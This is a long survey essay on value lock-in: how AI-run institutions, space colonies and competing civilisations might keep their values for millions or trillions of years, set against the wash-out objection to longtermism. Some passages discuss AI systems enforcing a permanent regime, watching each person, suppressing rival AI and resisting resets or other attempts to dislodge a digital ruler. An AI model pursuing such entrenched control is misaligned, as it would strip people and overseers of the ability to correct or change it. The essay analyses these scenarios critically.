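A local disaster can't destroy an institution that keeps copies of its records, machines and judges all over the world. As for global disasters, Ord estimates that natural catastrophes pose an existential risk to humanity of about one in 10,000 per century. If that risk stayed constant, a civilisation as fragile as ours would have a 37 per cent chance of avoiding such a catastrophe for a million years.

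AI systems should do much better. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten humanity as a whole mainly by filling the air with dust, which would block sunlight and kill crops for several years. Machines could run on nuclear power until the dust settled. Diseases wouldn't infect them, and error correction would make it very unlikely that a computer virus would evolve by accident. The Sun will probably kill off plants and animals in one to two billion years and consume Earth in seven to eight billion, so an institution would have to leave Earth to last longer than that.

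Rebels are a different kind of threat because they look for weaknesses. Many past regimes fell when soldiers or police joined a coup or stood aside. An institution run by loyal AI systems wouldn't depend on human soldiers or police, and its AI agents could far outnumber the people who might rebel.

At the extreme, the dominant power could assign one AI to watch each person. In 2022, hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent, or about $88,000 a year. Watching eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the world's economic output. The price of computation has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. If it fell by a factor of 100, the cost would be $7 trillion a year.

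Finnveden and his co-authors doubt that so much surveillance would be necessary. The institution would mainly need to stop people from building extremely destructive weapons and from leaving for places it didn't govern. It might also have to suppress AI more capable than its own, because its agents might not understand what such a system was doing. They are least sure about cybersecurity, because even a thousand scattered data centres offer little protection if the same attack works on the software they all run.

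Even one group that reached another star without permission could build up its strength for thousands of years and come back as a rival. The institution could prevent this by policing every launch indefinitely, or by settling everything within reach first, leaving emigrants with nowhere to go. An institution that gave up space technology to protect its values could only police launches.

The population would not have to be powerless, because the constitution could let people change the system by voting while preventing them from overthrowing it by force.

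### Millions of years and trillions

The paper presents its arguments about storing information and preventing disruption as solid. It expresses less certainty about keeping AI systems aligned, because it has no argument that identifies and excludes every possible source of drift.

They are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could stop changing altogether. Lasting for billions or trillions of years would require space travel and expose the institution to alien civilisations. It could also face physical events that nobody has foreseen, since we have studied a 13-billion-year-old universe scientifically for only a few centuries. Even if nothing else intervened, the institution would eventually run out of usable energy.

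Leaving aliens aside, the authors think it more likely than not that a trillion-year stable society is possible. They say the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20 per cent. This is the probability that such a society is feasible, so the probability that one will exist must be lower.

To have an even chance of lasting a million years, an institution must keep its risk of failure below about 7 in 10 million per year. For a trillion years, the limit is about 7 in 10 trillion. Humans could not run a test to show that an institution met either standard, so confidence has to come from understanding how it might fail. Lasting a million years is fairly believable because total stagnation is an option. To believe that an institution would last a trillion years, we would need to be confident that it could survive dangers nobody has yet imagined.

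### Karnofsky, Hanson and the missing rivals

Holden Karnofsky wrote a series of essays arguing that this could be the most important century in history, partly because of lock-in. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he acknowledged that lock-in was one of the less developed parts of his case. He had relied partly on informal notes by Riedel, who later co-wrote the Forethought paper.

Karnofsky asked why past rulers had failed to preserve their societies. The rulers died, new generations replaced old ones, natural events disrupted their plans, and no ruler could monitor everything. Many governments also wanted to improve things instead of keeping them as they were. Karnofsky thought technology could weaken all these causes of change. One of his examples is a virtual world of digital people that resets whenever some key feature changes.

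He was less sure about competition between societies. A government that controls everything at home can still be attacked from outside, and better technology also helps the attackers. This was the main point of a critique Hanson had published in July 2021, which Karnofsky's blog, Cold Takes, links to. According to Karnofsky, Hanson expected the population to grow until almost everyone had to work constantly just to survive.

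Karnofsky gave three reasons why military competition might end, and they roughly match Assadi's three safeguards. The first group to automate scientific research might gain the equivalent of a several-century lead within months and take control. Alternatively, rival powers might agree to divide up the galaxy, or space settlements might be so easy to defend that no one would attack them. He was "far from confident" in his thinking on the subject.

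The Forethought argument doesn't settle this disagreement, because it assumes that one power has already won. The competition Hanson describes can't change the values of an institution that has no rivals. If several powers remain, each may have to adopt whatever AI designs work best, even if those designs have less stable goals. The argument would then apply only if the powers could agree on joint enforcement, or if each could reliably defend itself against the others.

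Karnofsky adds that unrestrained competition could also produce a predictable future, dominated by whoever was most aggressive and productive. He contrasts this with "true dynamism", in which people remain free and events remain unpredictable. To preserve that dynamism, people might have to deliberately prevent both lock-in and unrestrained competition, which would require some very durable rules.

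### Stable files and stable power

Formation Research, a group that works on the risks of lock-in, accepts the claim that redundancy and error correction would give an institution high "baseline stability", meaning that only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action could disrupt it. The group regards this stability as a danger. It points out that even North Korea's regime has varied from one leader to the next, whereas a digital ruler could avoid such variation.

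The group goes further than Finnveden and his co-authors by concluding that a digital ruler could preserve its control without error "in perpetuity". Error correction can preserve a ruler's values, but the ruler's power also depends on what rivals and rebels do, and it could still lose a war against them.

The group's proposed remedies also show how hard such a ruler would be to dislodge. One is to make the system's behaviour less rigid by adding random errors. If the ruler compares many copies, however, it will correct any errors that don't affect most of them at once. Errors large enough to get through would probably also make the system worse at its legitimate work.

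Another proposal is to restart the system regularly, which would interrupt its control and might return its values to an earlier state. But Finnveden and his co-authors propose regular resets as one of the main ways to preserve values. A restart would weaken the ruler's control only if it gave others time to act or erased the values that the ruler wanted to keep. Someone would also have to build in the restarts before the system became powerful enough to remove them. The group limits its proposals to roughly human-level systems and says that some of them would fail against a superintelligence.

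### Would anyone build it?

Finnveden and his co-authors give several reasons why people might want such an institution. Some dictators have wanted lasting influence. Libertarians might want a permanent ban on interfering with individual freedom, and many groups might want one on weapons that could destroy civilisation. People unsure about their values might still want stable conditions in which to think about them. An AI-rich society might also be wealthy enough to pay for stability without giving up much else.

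The paper's most persuasive reason doesn't require anyone to want a permanent order. If AI made technology and politics move many times faster, people in power might face centuries' worth of upheaval within their lifetimes. They would need a very stable system just to survive and keep their positions. Once they had set up central enforcement and continuous checks on AI systems, extending the system's life from a century to a thousand years might take few extra resources. The paper accepts that each extension might instead take more resources than the last.

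Even without a deliberate plan, a civilisation's drifting goals might eventually settle, as a single agent's might. Tomasik compares this to a golf ball that rolls around until it falls into a hole. If a civilisation has a one in 1,000 chance per century of falling into such a state and never leaves, it has about a 63 per cent chance of being there within 100,000 years and is almost certain to be there within a million. But the argument depends on how hard the state is to leave. If the civilisation also has a one in 1,000 chance per century of leaving, it will spend only half its time there in the long run.

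Tomasik also gives reasons to expect more drift before values lock in. Evolution changes human brains slowly, while someone can rewrite a computer's goals in a moment, so advanced AI might speed up value change unless people worked hard to prevent it. It may be very difficult to prove that a complicated learning system will keep its goals when it improves itself, and competing systems may not have time to try. Keeping a human in charge of major decisions might not help if the human couldn't understand them.

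The AI researcher Paul Christiano has suggested how the mix of values could become more stable without a dominant institution. Machines could adopt their owners' values more faithfully than employees or children do, and owners would no longer have to pay much of their wealth to workers with other values. A group that started with 10 per cent of the world's resources could then expect to keep about 10 per cent. Tomasik replies that this figure is only an average. Investments fail, wars destroy some countries more than others, and coalitions confiscate the property of those they dislike. The values themselves might also change, and then a group's share today would predict very little.

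He is particularly sceptical that present human values will be the ones to last. He imagines a small mammal 50 million years ago noticing that tails had been getting longer and concluding that they would keep getting longer forever. People who expect compassion to keep growing because it has grown for a few centuries may be making the same mistake. He also argues that it would be surprising if we were the one form of life in billions of years whose values happened to be preserved. That argument is a reasonable starting point, but it is weaker if our generation is the first that can build machines to preserve its values.

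Tomasik calls it very unclear whether a future civilisation will preserve its goals. He leans towards thinking that this would be "pretty hard", but doesn't give a probability. The Forethought argument assumes that a singleton of some kind will eventually control Earth. In *Summary of My Beliefs and Values on Big Questions*, Tomasik puts the chance of this at 72 per cent, while warning that most of his figures are quick intuitive guesses. A singleton could still let its values drift, so his probability of lasting goal preservation under one ruler would have to be lower than 72 per cent.

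## Distant colonies and civilisations of other origin

An institution that governs a single planet can consult a judge, inspect a worker or send in the police within hours. In the seventh case, the colonies are too far away for any of that. If a colony 1,000 light-years away asks whether the first article still requires libraries, no answer can reach it in under 2,000 years. If it rebels, the capital finds out 1,000 years later, and a fleet travelling at half the speed of light needs another 2,000 years to get there. Any unity among the colonies must therefore come mostly from the goals and rules they took with them.

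### Governing from a distance

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together with communication delays of up to about three months, roughly the time a ship took to sail from England to Australia in the nineteenth century. A radio message to the nearest star would take about seventeen times as long. Nobody knows how quickly a government's control weakens as delays grow beyond three months, and rulers who lived for thousands of years might tolerate longer ones.

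In Overcoming Bias' *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson predicts that a strong world government would foresee the problems with distant colonies. Including colonists in decisions as equals would slow everything down, while letting colonies govern themselves could allow values to drift and competition to resume. A single colony that broke away and kept expanding could undo the restraint of all the others. The government might therefore ban settlement beyond some manageable distance. Sending soldiers with the settlers might not help. One reader asked why a garrison 25 light-years away, with no replacements expected for generations, would keep obeying orders.

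A government could also let expeditions leave under permanent constraints. In Overcoming Bias' *Our Likely Future Filter*, Hanson calls this "pretty unlikely" because it seems so hard to do. The nightwatchman essay proposes something very similar, in which every probe would carry a superintelligent AI, the nightwatchman. It would stay more powerful than anyone else in the colony and enforce a short code: respect other people's property, don't destroy the universe, and don't create astronomical amounts of suffering. The colonists could otherwise live as they liked, but no probe could leave the colony without carrying a copy of the nightwatchman.

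This code would fix a few rules and leave most values free to drift. The founders could add libraries to it, but the essay proposes restricting the code to harms on a galactic scale, and acknowledges that even a short code would be a lock-in event. Colonists could vote on amendments, but collecting the votes at the centre of the Milky Way and announcing the result at the edge would take about 100,000 years.

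The nightwatchmen would have to be extraordinarily reliable, because the aim is to expect far less than one failure in the entire future. With one at each of 2 × 10²¹ stars, a lifetime failure risk of 5 × 10⁻²² each would still mean one expected failure. As with the probe's goal file, comparing copies would not protect against a flaw they all shared. Using many designs would prevent one flaw from disabling every nightwatchman, but would also make a fault in at least one design more likely. The essay's writers say they would probably oppose their own proposal if nobody could guarantee that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow code.

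### War between descendants

The writer Phil Torres argued in the journal *Futures* in 2018 that colonising space could make human extinction more likely. Torres summarised the argument for the magazine Nautilus:

1. Settlers on different worlds will evolve in different directions, and will also redesign their own bodies and brains, until they are separate species.
2. They will develop different languages, religions and political systems, and find it harder and harder to understand one another. Some may doubt that the others are conscious.
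3. Without trust, each will treat its neighbours' defences as preparations for an attack and arm itself in response. International relations scholars call this the security dilemma, and it can lead to war even if everyone wants peace.
4. No cosmic government could keep order, because help would arrive far too late.
5. Deterrence would also fail. With billions of species about, a victim might not know whom to retaliate against, and a nervous neighbour might strike first to be safe.

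Torres was inspired by the political scientist Daniel Deudney, whose book *Dark Skies* warns of wars between planets and of totalitarian government. Crawford, in *Brightening the Skies*, replies that we should take these risks seriously but may be able to reduce them.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković is much less conciliatory in his reply to Torres, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. He argues that aggression, territoriality and favouritism towards kin are products of natural selection, and that minds which no longer reproduce biologically will leave them behind. He also accuses Torres of treating all distances alike. Delays of minutes or hours within the solar system hardly matter, and he compares delays of years or decades to those of ancient empires, especially if people live much longer. Only delays of millennia or more would have the effects Torres describes.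 (If Kohler is right about the three months, Ćirković is too relaxed about the nearest stars.)

Ćirković adds that Torres's argument would also apply if everyone stayed on Earth, because people who can redesign themselves will diverge there too and can attack one another far more easily. If diversity leads to war, the argument supports suppressing diversity everywhere, which he finds repugnant. This is a fair objection to using the argument against space settlement in particular, but it doesn't show that diverse settlers would live in peace.

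His claim about aggression is harder to accept. In the same paper he argues that a spaceship-maximiser would defeat a paperclip-maximiser, so that paperclip-maximising would almost disappear. That is natural selection, which he had said these minds would leave behind. He may also be wrong about who would win, because a paperclip-maximiser with any foresight would build spaceships first, like Shulman's Eudaimonians.

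Torres and Ćirković both assume that the settlers' minds will change a great deal, but they disagree about whether the changes will make them hostile or peaceful. The library probe's descendants might not change at all. If every colony runs on an exact copy of the same goal, the first three steps of Torres's argument do not apply. Each colony can predict what its neighbour wants by consulting its own goal file, and it has no reason to care which of them builds the next library. This would not hold if the goal referred to its holder, as "keep me alive" does, because identical copies could then want incompatible things.

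Colonies would also need to be able to trust that their neighbours had copied the goal faithfully. A colony that has kept its goal for a million years may still worry that a neighbouring colony has not, and it can't send an inspector and hear back within a human lifetime. Error correction can't rule out a goal changing through learning, so two colonies that have both kept the goal might still arm against each other.

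### When a defender can hold a star

Mistrust matters much less if attacks aren't worthwhile. A situation is defence-dominant if holding territory takes far less effort and fewer resources than conquering it. Castles and trenches gave defenders this advantage until attackers found ways to overcome them. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill suggests that the advantage could become permanent in space if it still exists once technology has stopped improving. The first owners of each star system could then keep it indefinitely unless they traded it or gave it away. Under a rule of "finders keepers", whichever groups were most powerful when settlement began would control almost everything afterwards. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time.

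How much a defender has left for other uses depends on the size of its advantage over an attacker. Suppose, for illustration, that a star system is worth 100 units to whoever holds it, and that each unit used for defence forces an attacker to use k units. The defender then needs 100/k units to make an attack unprofitable. If k is 100, defence takes 1 unit and leaves 99 for other uses. If k is 10, it takes 10 and leaves 90. If k is 1, it takes all 100.

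With k at 100, library-builders and Locusts could live side by side for as long as their stars lasted. As k falls, settlers must spend more of their resources on weapons, and any who refuse lose their systems to those who are better armed. Selection then resumes, favouring whatever values make settlers better at war.

Even a very large k protects a system only against conquest, not against drift or competition among its own inhabitants. Outsiders could also spread their values to it by radio. Ćirković thinks anyone who wanted to spread an ideology between stars would send messages or self-reproducing software instead of warships, though he expects defences against these to improve as well.

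In his essay *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge considers what a war between galaxies might involve. He warns that he isn't a physicist and could easily be wrong about specifics. As Rob Wiblin explains in a talk for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Millidge imagines two civilisations that each control a whole galaxy, 2.5 million light-years apart, with technology that has reached its limits. An attacker has three main weapons.

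A laser attack would arrive without warning, and a civilisation that could combine the output of its stars into a single beam of 10³⁵ watts could break up a planet like Earth in about a thousandth of a second. But an attacker 2.5 million light years away sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Over those 5 million years, a change of just one metre per second in a space habitat's speed would move it about a thousand times the distance between Earth and the Sun from its expected position.

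Projectiles travelling close to the speed of light can steer towards a moving target, but they are slower than light, so a defender who saw one launched at 90 per cent of light speed would have over 250,000 years to prepare. A small push from a laser is enough to make the projectile miss, and the push takes far less energy than the launch did.

Invasion fleets are the least promising form of attack. As the passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) explains, the ships have to slow down at the other end, so the attacker must also accelerate the fuel they will need for braking. Their exhaust would also reveal their position for thousands of years while they braked.

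Wiblin concludes that the universe probably ends up as a stable patchwork in which each galaxy belongs to whoever settled it first. Even an agent that wanted only paperclips would make more of them by staying in its own territory than by attacking others. He makes an exception for attackers who want to destroy a civilisation for its own sake.

Wiblin points out that the defender's advantage grows with distance, so it must be smaller between close neighbours. At ten light-years, the attacker's information is only 20 years out of date when the beam arrives. The same habitat would have moved about 630,000 kilometres off course, less than twice the distance to the Moon, and its defenders would have about 13 months' warning of a projectile travelling at 90 per cent of light speed. That may still be enough to protect it. Ćirković also believes that defenders of planetary systems would have an overwhelming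 advantage, partly because they could destroy whatever the attacker had come for, and because billions of undefended stars would be easier to take. But he gives no calculations and says there have been no serious strategic studies. The case for lasting borders therefore looks stronger between galaxies than between neighbouring stars, but MacAskill's argument depends on lasting borders in both places.

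A civilisation's safety also depends on how it lives. Millidge's ideal defender takes its stars apart and scatters the material among billions of habitats on unpredictable orbits. A civilisation that wants a library in orbit around every star can't do this because it needs to leave its stars in place, where they are easy to find. It could surround them with lasers and sensors, but it would still be easier to hurt than a neighbour that could pursue its goal anywhere. So even if defenders generally have the advantage, some values may be much harder to defend than others.

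Some attacks might have no defence. Physicists have speculated that empty space could collapse into a more stable state, creating a bubble that would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Damon Binder, whom the nightwatchman essay cites, puts the chance that anyone could ever trigger this deliberately at about 25 per cent. Ćirković regards the whole idea as pure speculation. He is equally dismissive of weapons that could destroy galaxies, since pulling apart the stars of the Milky Way would take at least ten million years and energy equivalent to the mass of more than 3,000 Suns.

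### Neighbours of other origin

Settlers from Earth might also meet civilisations that never shared any of their goals. The best-known attempt to estimate when comes from Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. They model "grabby" civilisations, which by definition:

- expand in every direction at the same constant speed until they meet one another;
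- visibly change the regions they control;
- appear at random places, and more often as the universe ages, but never inside a region that another already controls;
- last until another grabby civilisation displaces them.

The model has three parameters. The first, n, determines how quickly the chance of a new civilisation rises with time. Suppose life has to get through n very unlikely steps, each of which would normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing them all by time t is then proportional to tⁿ. Hanson and his co-authors use 6 as their middle estimate for n, based on the timing of major events in Earth's history. With n = 6, doubling the time available makes success 64 times as likely.

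Many stars will last far longer than the Sun, some about 2,000 times as long. If their planets can support advanced life, nearly all of it should appear long after today, which makes it puzzling that we are here so early. The proposed explanation is that grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, so any civilisation that finds it empty must appear before then.

The second parameter sets how common the civilisations are. Hanson and his co-authors estimate it by treating today's date as a typical date for one to begin. The third parameter is the speed at which civilisations expand, which Hanson and his co-authors infer from our not seeing any. If a civilisation set out from a billion light-years away at half the speed of light, we could see it for a billion years before it arrived (ignoring the expansion of space). At 90 per cent of light speed, we could see it for only about 110 million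 years. An empty-looking sky is therefore much easier to reconcile with fast civilisations than with slow ones.

They estimate that such civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe. If our descendants expand too, they will probably meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. Two of their scenarios give these times until contact:

| Speed and power | 1 per cent chance by | 25 per cent chance by | 75 per cent chance by |
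|---|---|---|---|
| Half of light speed, n = 6 | 19 million years | 488 million years | 2.2 billion years |
| Three-quarters of light speed, n = 12 | 6 million years | 188 million years | 882 million years |

If civilisations stop expanding where they meet, each ends up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Even the higher figure is only about 0.15 per cent of the 20 billion galaxies that Ord counts as reachable. The race for unclaimed galaxies would then end when civilisations met, long before the expansion of the universe would have ended it. Shulman's Eudaimonians could start building good lives sooner, but in far fewer galaxies.

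These estimates rest on very little data. The puzzle about our early arrival largely disappears if life needs few unlikely steps and planets around small, long-lived stars can't support advanced life. Hanson and his co-authors accept this, but object that it assumes advanced life can arise only in places much like Earth. A more basic worry is that the estimate of how common these civilisations are comes from a single date, that of our own arrival. Hanson's group replies that a single observation can still be informative, just as one jump on a strange planet tells you something about its gravity. That seems right, but an observation from one place doesn't tell us much about other places.

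An empty sky also has other explanations. Kent (2011), in *Too Damned Quiet?*, suggests that species that advertise themselves may tend to get wiped out, or that intelligent species may keep quiet for fear of this. Strong defence dominance would make his first suggestion less plausible for mature civilisations, but not for young ones. Wiblin notes that a species confined to one planet on a predictable orbit is extremely vulnerable. Perhaps most civilisations ban expansion, as Hanson thinks ours might. His model requires only a few that expand, since these could fill the space the others left empty.

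MacAskill is more cautious, giving a roughly 50 per cent chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe if nobody from Earth did.

### What contact would do to lock-in

The model does not specify what happens when two civilisations meet, and Hanson and his co-authors say only that the two might fight or maintain a peaceful border. If defence is as strong as Wiblin believes, a border seems more likely. Each civilisation's values could then remain locked in on its own side, and the library probe's descendants would keep their goal but build no libraries beyond the border. If attackers have the advantage, contact could end a regime that had been stable for a billion years, however well it had copied its constitution.

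If the estimates are right, a trillion-year regime would meet its first alien civilisation within about 0.2 per cent of its intended lifetime. Finnveden et al. leave aliens out of their estimate for such a regime.

Contact would be most dangerous for an institution that had protected its values by halting technology and staying on Earth, because it would have only one planet and old weapons. Ćirković is confident in defenders but explicitly excludes cases of huge technological imbalance. Hanson warns that a civilisation which bans its own expansion would be at a great disadvantage against one that hasn't.

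Peaceful contact could change values too. Each side might adopt some of the other's goals to make its promises credible when they bargain, as the probes in the first case did. The two sides might also persuade each other. An institution could prevent this by refusing to listen, but then it couldn't trade or negotiate a truce.

If settlers had been expanding at half the speed of light for a billion years, news that they had met another civilisation would take 500 million years to reach their home system, even without the expansion of space. The colonies on the border would have to rely on the instructions they already had to decide whether to fight, trade or listen.

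## How long early choices would go on mattering

The colonies on that border would be following instructions written hundreds of millions of years earlier. Suppose the founders had hesitated on launch day between building libraries and building observatories. If the colonies still build whichever the founders picked, a decision made in an afternoon has shaped thousands of galaxies. But drift, rivals or persuasion might have changed the colonies' goals so often that they would now want the same things whichever goal they started with.

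People who doubt that we can influence the far future often say that the effects of our actions will "wash out". Forethought's *Better Futures*, a series of essays that includes MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, says an action's effects wash out by a certain date if the action makes no predictable difference, or only a negligible one, to the value of anything afterwards. The effects may still be enormous. Stepping on a beetle could change who is alive in a thousand years, but nobody can predict whether the change would be for better or worse.

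In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that probabilities compound over time. Even if we might reasonably guess that an action would do more good than harm a billion years from now, the chance of its doing any good by then would be tiny. For example, if an effect has a 99 per cent chance of surviving each century, its chance of surviving a billion years is a decimal that begins with over 43,000 zeros after the point.

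Many people who accept the objection make an exception for extinction, because an extinct species doesn't come back. *Possible misconceptions about strong longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls conditions like this "attractor states", because once the world enters one, it tends to stay there for a very long time. We don't need a detailed forecast of the next billion years to see that avoiding such a state could matter for that long. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, discuss extinction separately from other persistent states that we might steer towards or away from.

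MacAskill thinks extinction is less of an exception than it looks. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, he thinks it more than 50 per cent likely that another species would build a civilisation before Earth became uninhabitable. If none did, he gives aliens about a 50 per cent chance of eventually settling our region. With both chances at 50 per cent, the region would stay empty in a quarter of cases. If whoever replaced us were as good as our descendants, preventing human extinction would be worth 75 per cent less than it first appears.

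### What a lower drift rate is worth

Suppose the founders' choice affects what the settlers want, and that every year there is the same small chance, r, that something erases the effect. The effect then has a probability of e⁻ʳᵗ of lasting t years, and it lasts 1/r years on average. If a lineage of probes copies itself every 300 years and loses its goal in one of every thousand rounds of copying, r is about one in 300,000 per year, and the lineage should keep its goal for about 300,000 years on average.

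On a single planet, where about as much is at stake every year, the expected effect of the choice is also proportional to 1/r. Settlers who expand in all directions at a constant speed control a volume that grows with the cube of time. If the value at stake in year t is kt³, where k depends on their speed and on how much a given volume of space is worth, the expected effect is

∫₀^∞ kt³e⁻ʳᵗ dt = 6k/r⁴

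Dividing r by ten multiplies the expected effect by 10,000, because the difference lasts ten times as long on average and the settlers fill a thousand times the volume over periods ten times as long.

Most of the expected effect comes from cases in which the difference lasts unusually long. If the difference has a one-in-a-million chance of disappearing each year, there is a 63 per cent chance that it will be gone within a million years, but 98 per cent of its expected effect comes after that. The year that contributes most is about three million years away, when there is only a 5 per cent chance that the difference still exists.

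The formula assumes that r never changes, that settlement starts immediately and continues at a constant speed, and that every region is equally valuable. The expected total is the same whether one event erases the difference everywhere or each colony loses its goal separately at the same rate, but separate losses make an all-or-nothing result less likely.

The fourth-power rule also has limits. If r is one in a billion, the peak is three billion years away, and if Hanson and his co-authors are right, the settlers will probably have met another civilisation by then. Even in an otherwise empty universe, by Ord's figures, craft could reach almost all the accessible galaxies within 100 billion years. After that, hardly any new territory would remain, so cutting r tenfold would multiply the expected effect by only about ten. Once 1/r exceeds the time that usable energy will last, reducing r further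 achieves almost nothing.

### Tarsney's two models

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2022) uses this kind of calculation to test longtermism, the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions might affect the very long-run future. He compares two ways to spend $1 million. Spending it on public health programmes in poor countries would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life, which he treats as one unit of value. He assumes that spending it on research into risks that could end civilisation would raise our chance of surviving the next thousand years by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

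That figure is deliberately pessimistic. Tarsney supposes that if humanity spent a thousand years working only on its survival, it could raise its chance of surviving by one percentage point. He then attributes a share of that increase to the $1 million, in proportion to the labour it buys.

His r is the rate of "exogenous nullifying events", after which it no longer matters whether the research succeeded. A negative event destroys the civilisation that the research saved. A positive one creates a civilisation where there would otherwise have been none, such as when another intelligent species evolves on Earth. In the cubic-growth model, the expected value of the research is

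p × ∫₀ᵀ [vₑ + vₛ n(st)] e⁻ʳᵗ dt

- p is the increase in our chance of surviving the next thousand years, and t counts the years after that.
- vₑ is the value of civilisation on Earth per year, which he sets at 6 billion years of healthy life.
- vₛ is the value of each settled star per year. He assumes an average of 300 million people living good lives around each one.
- s is the speed of expansion, a tenth of the speed of light, and n(st) is the number of stars within the distance covered by year t.
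- T is when the last stars burn out, in about 100 trillion years.

The steady-state model assumes that humanity never leaves the solar system. It drops the term for stars and sets T at 500 million years. The results below are in units of 10,000 years of healthy life, so the research beats public health if its value is above 1.

| r per year | Expected life of the effect | Value in the steady-state model | Value in the cubic-growth model |
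|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 years | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 years | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 million years | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 million years | 0.12 | 1.5 billion |
| 1 in 100 million | 100 million years | 1.2 | 4.4 trillion |

In the cubic-growth model, the research is the better choice if r is below 0.000135 per year, which means the effect has an expected life of more than about 7,400 years. In the steady-state model, r must be below 0.000000012 per year, which means an expected life of more than 83 million years.

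At first, each tenfold fall in r multiplies the cubic-growth result by almost 10,000, as the formula predicts. The fall from one in a million to one in 10 million multiplies it by only 32, because by then the settlers have filled the Milky Way, and the space beyond has far fewer stars per unit of volume.

The steady-state threshold is very sensitive to the other assumptions. If the $1 million raised our chance of survival by one in 10 billion, and the solar system produced 100 times as much value per year as Earth does today, the threshold would rise to 0.006. The cubic-growth threshold changes much less because it depends on the fourth power of r. Making the research 10,000 times as effective would raise it only about tenfold.

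Nobody knows r, and Tarsney argues that even a small chance that r is very low can dominate the calculation. Suppose there is only a one in 1,000 chance that humanity will settle space and, if it does, a one in 1,000 chance that r is one in a million or less. Those two chances alone give the research an expected value of 47 units. Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism holds if we simply maximise expected value, but he worries that it may depend on tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs. He also sees some reason to plan on a scale of thousands or millions of years instead of billions.

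### When a lasting goal makes little difference

Tarsney's example is about survival, but he suspects that r is higher for attempts to change values or institutions. Later generations can undo a reform more easily than an extinction, and they may introduce the reform anyway if we fail to.

In a simple model, how long an early choice matters depends on the stability of both the chosen goal and the alternative. Suppose a civilisation that builds libraries switches to observatories with probability a per year, and one that builds observatories switches to libraries with probability b. If both chances are small, the effect of starting with one goal instead of the other fades at a rate of a + b. The founders might protect the library goal so well that a is one in a billion. But if observatory-builders would switch to libraries after about a thousand years anyway, the founders' choice matters for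 only about a thousand years, even though the library goal could last about a billion.

Tarsney considers a similar problem for the value of saving a civilisation. The civilisation might last for billions of years but wander between good and bad political systems or moral norms. Saving it would then have permanent effects but almost no expected value. He doubts that the good and bad periods would cancel out so exactly, but thinks the worry deserves investigation.

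### Why MacAskill prefers "path-dependence"

Tarsney keeps r constant partly for simplicity. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill argues that the main causes of social change may soon weaken, which would make r fall. To answer the wash-out objection, he looks for effects that could easily have failed to happen, that will last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably change how valuable we should expect the future to be. He calls this "persistent path-dependence".

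He avoids relying on the term "lock-in" because it suggests a state that nobody can leave. In some of the cases that worry him most, the people in power could change society at any time but never want to. Defining lock-in as a state that persists doesn't work well either, because a loose definition would include a pleasant, open society that happened to last for thousands of years, while a strict one would exclude a society that could never escape a cycle of boom and bust. An early event might also affect the far future without preserving anything in particular. For example, it might matter for billions of years whether the United States or China became dominant after the arrival of superintelligent AI, even if the winner's system of government later changed beyond recognition.

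MacAskill accepts that Finnveden and his co-authors avoid most of these problems by defining lock-in as a large fall in uncertainty. But he argues that lock-in then means only a large amount of predictable path-dependence, with no clear point where it begins. He adds that the term confused readers of his drafts and may lead people to underestimate how much they can change.

### What might stop values changing

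MacAskill's first mechanism, an institution run by AI systems, comes from the Forethought paper on lock-in. Several others concern what individuals could do with better technology.

- **Immortality.** Death has always limited how long anyone's values stay in power. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AI to imitate him, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Such a regime might last indefinitely without outside interference, although copies of Stalin might not trust one another for long.
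- **Designed successors.** A ruler who could choose the preferences of new minds wouldn't have to watch or frighten them, since they would sincerely approve of the regime. The same could happen without a dictator if everyone built the moral views of the day into their children and machines. Moral progress may depend on new generations growing up without their elders' convictions, as scientific progress perhaps does.
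- **Self-modification.** A religious believer could make their faith immune to evidence, and others might do the same with their politics to prove their loyalty. Some preferences would also protect themselves, such as a wish to obey a certain teacher and to keep having that wish.

Other changes would remove sources of disruption. Once a civilisation had discovered almost everything it could, new inventions would no longer upset its politics, and better forecasting would help its leaders avoid mistakes. If a few people held most of the world's power, they would face less competition. A dictator might still reflect carefully or give up power, but would never have to listen to opposing arguments. If several powers remained, strong defences could protect each one from conquest.

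The argument from technological maturity is weaker than it first appears. If inventions and economic growth cause much of the change in our values, values should change more slowly once both have slowed down. But Assadi points out that slower change also gives selection more time to work. The end of invention might therefore strengthen the effect of selection on values, unless something also restrained competition.

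### Lock-in escape velocity

A government could make its power permanent in stages. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can be fairly sure of staying in office for 10 years. They use that time to secure another 20 years, then those 20 to secure 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and thinks it may already be possible. The US Founding Fathers, for instance, wrote liberal values into a constitution that has lasted over two centuries. If the United States won the race to superintelligence and based AI-enforced institutions on those values, the founders' choices might last for an extremely long time.

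If each period is twice as long as the last but the risk per period stays the same, the leaders will probably still lose power eventually. With a 90 per cent chance of getting through each period, they have a 35 per cent chance of still being in power after ten periods, or about 10,000 years, and a 4 per cent chance after thirty, or about 11 billion years. Those odds are far better than under a constant risk of 10 per cent per decade. If the risk also halves from one period to the next, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, they have about an 81 per cent chance of never losing power.

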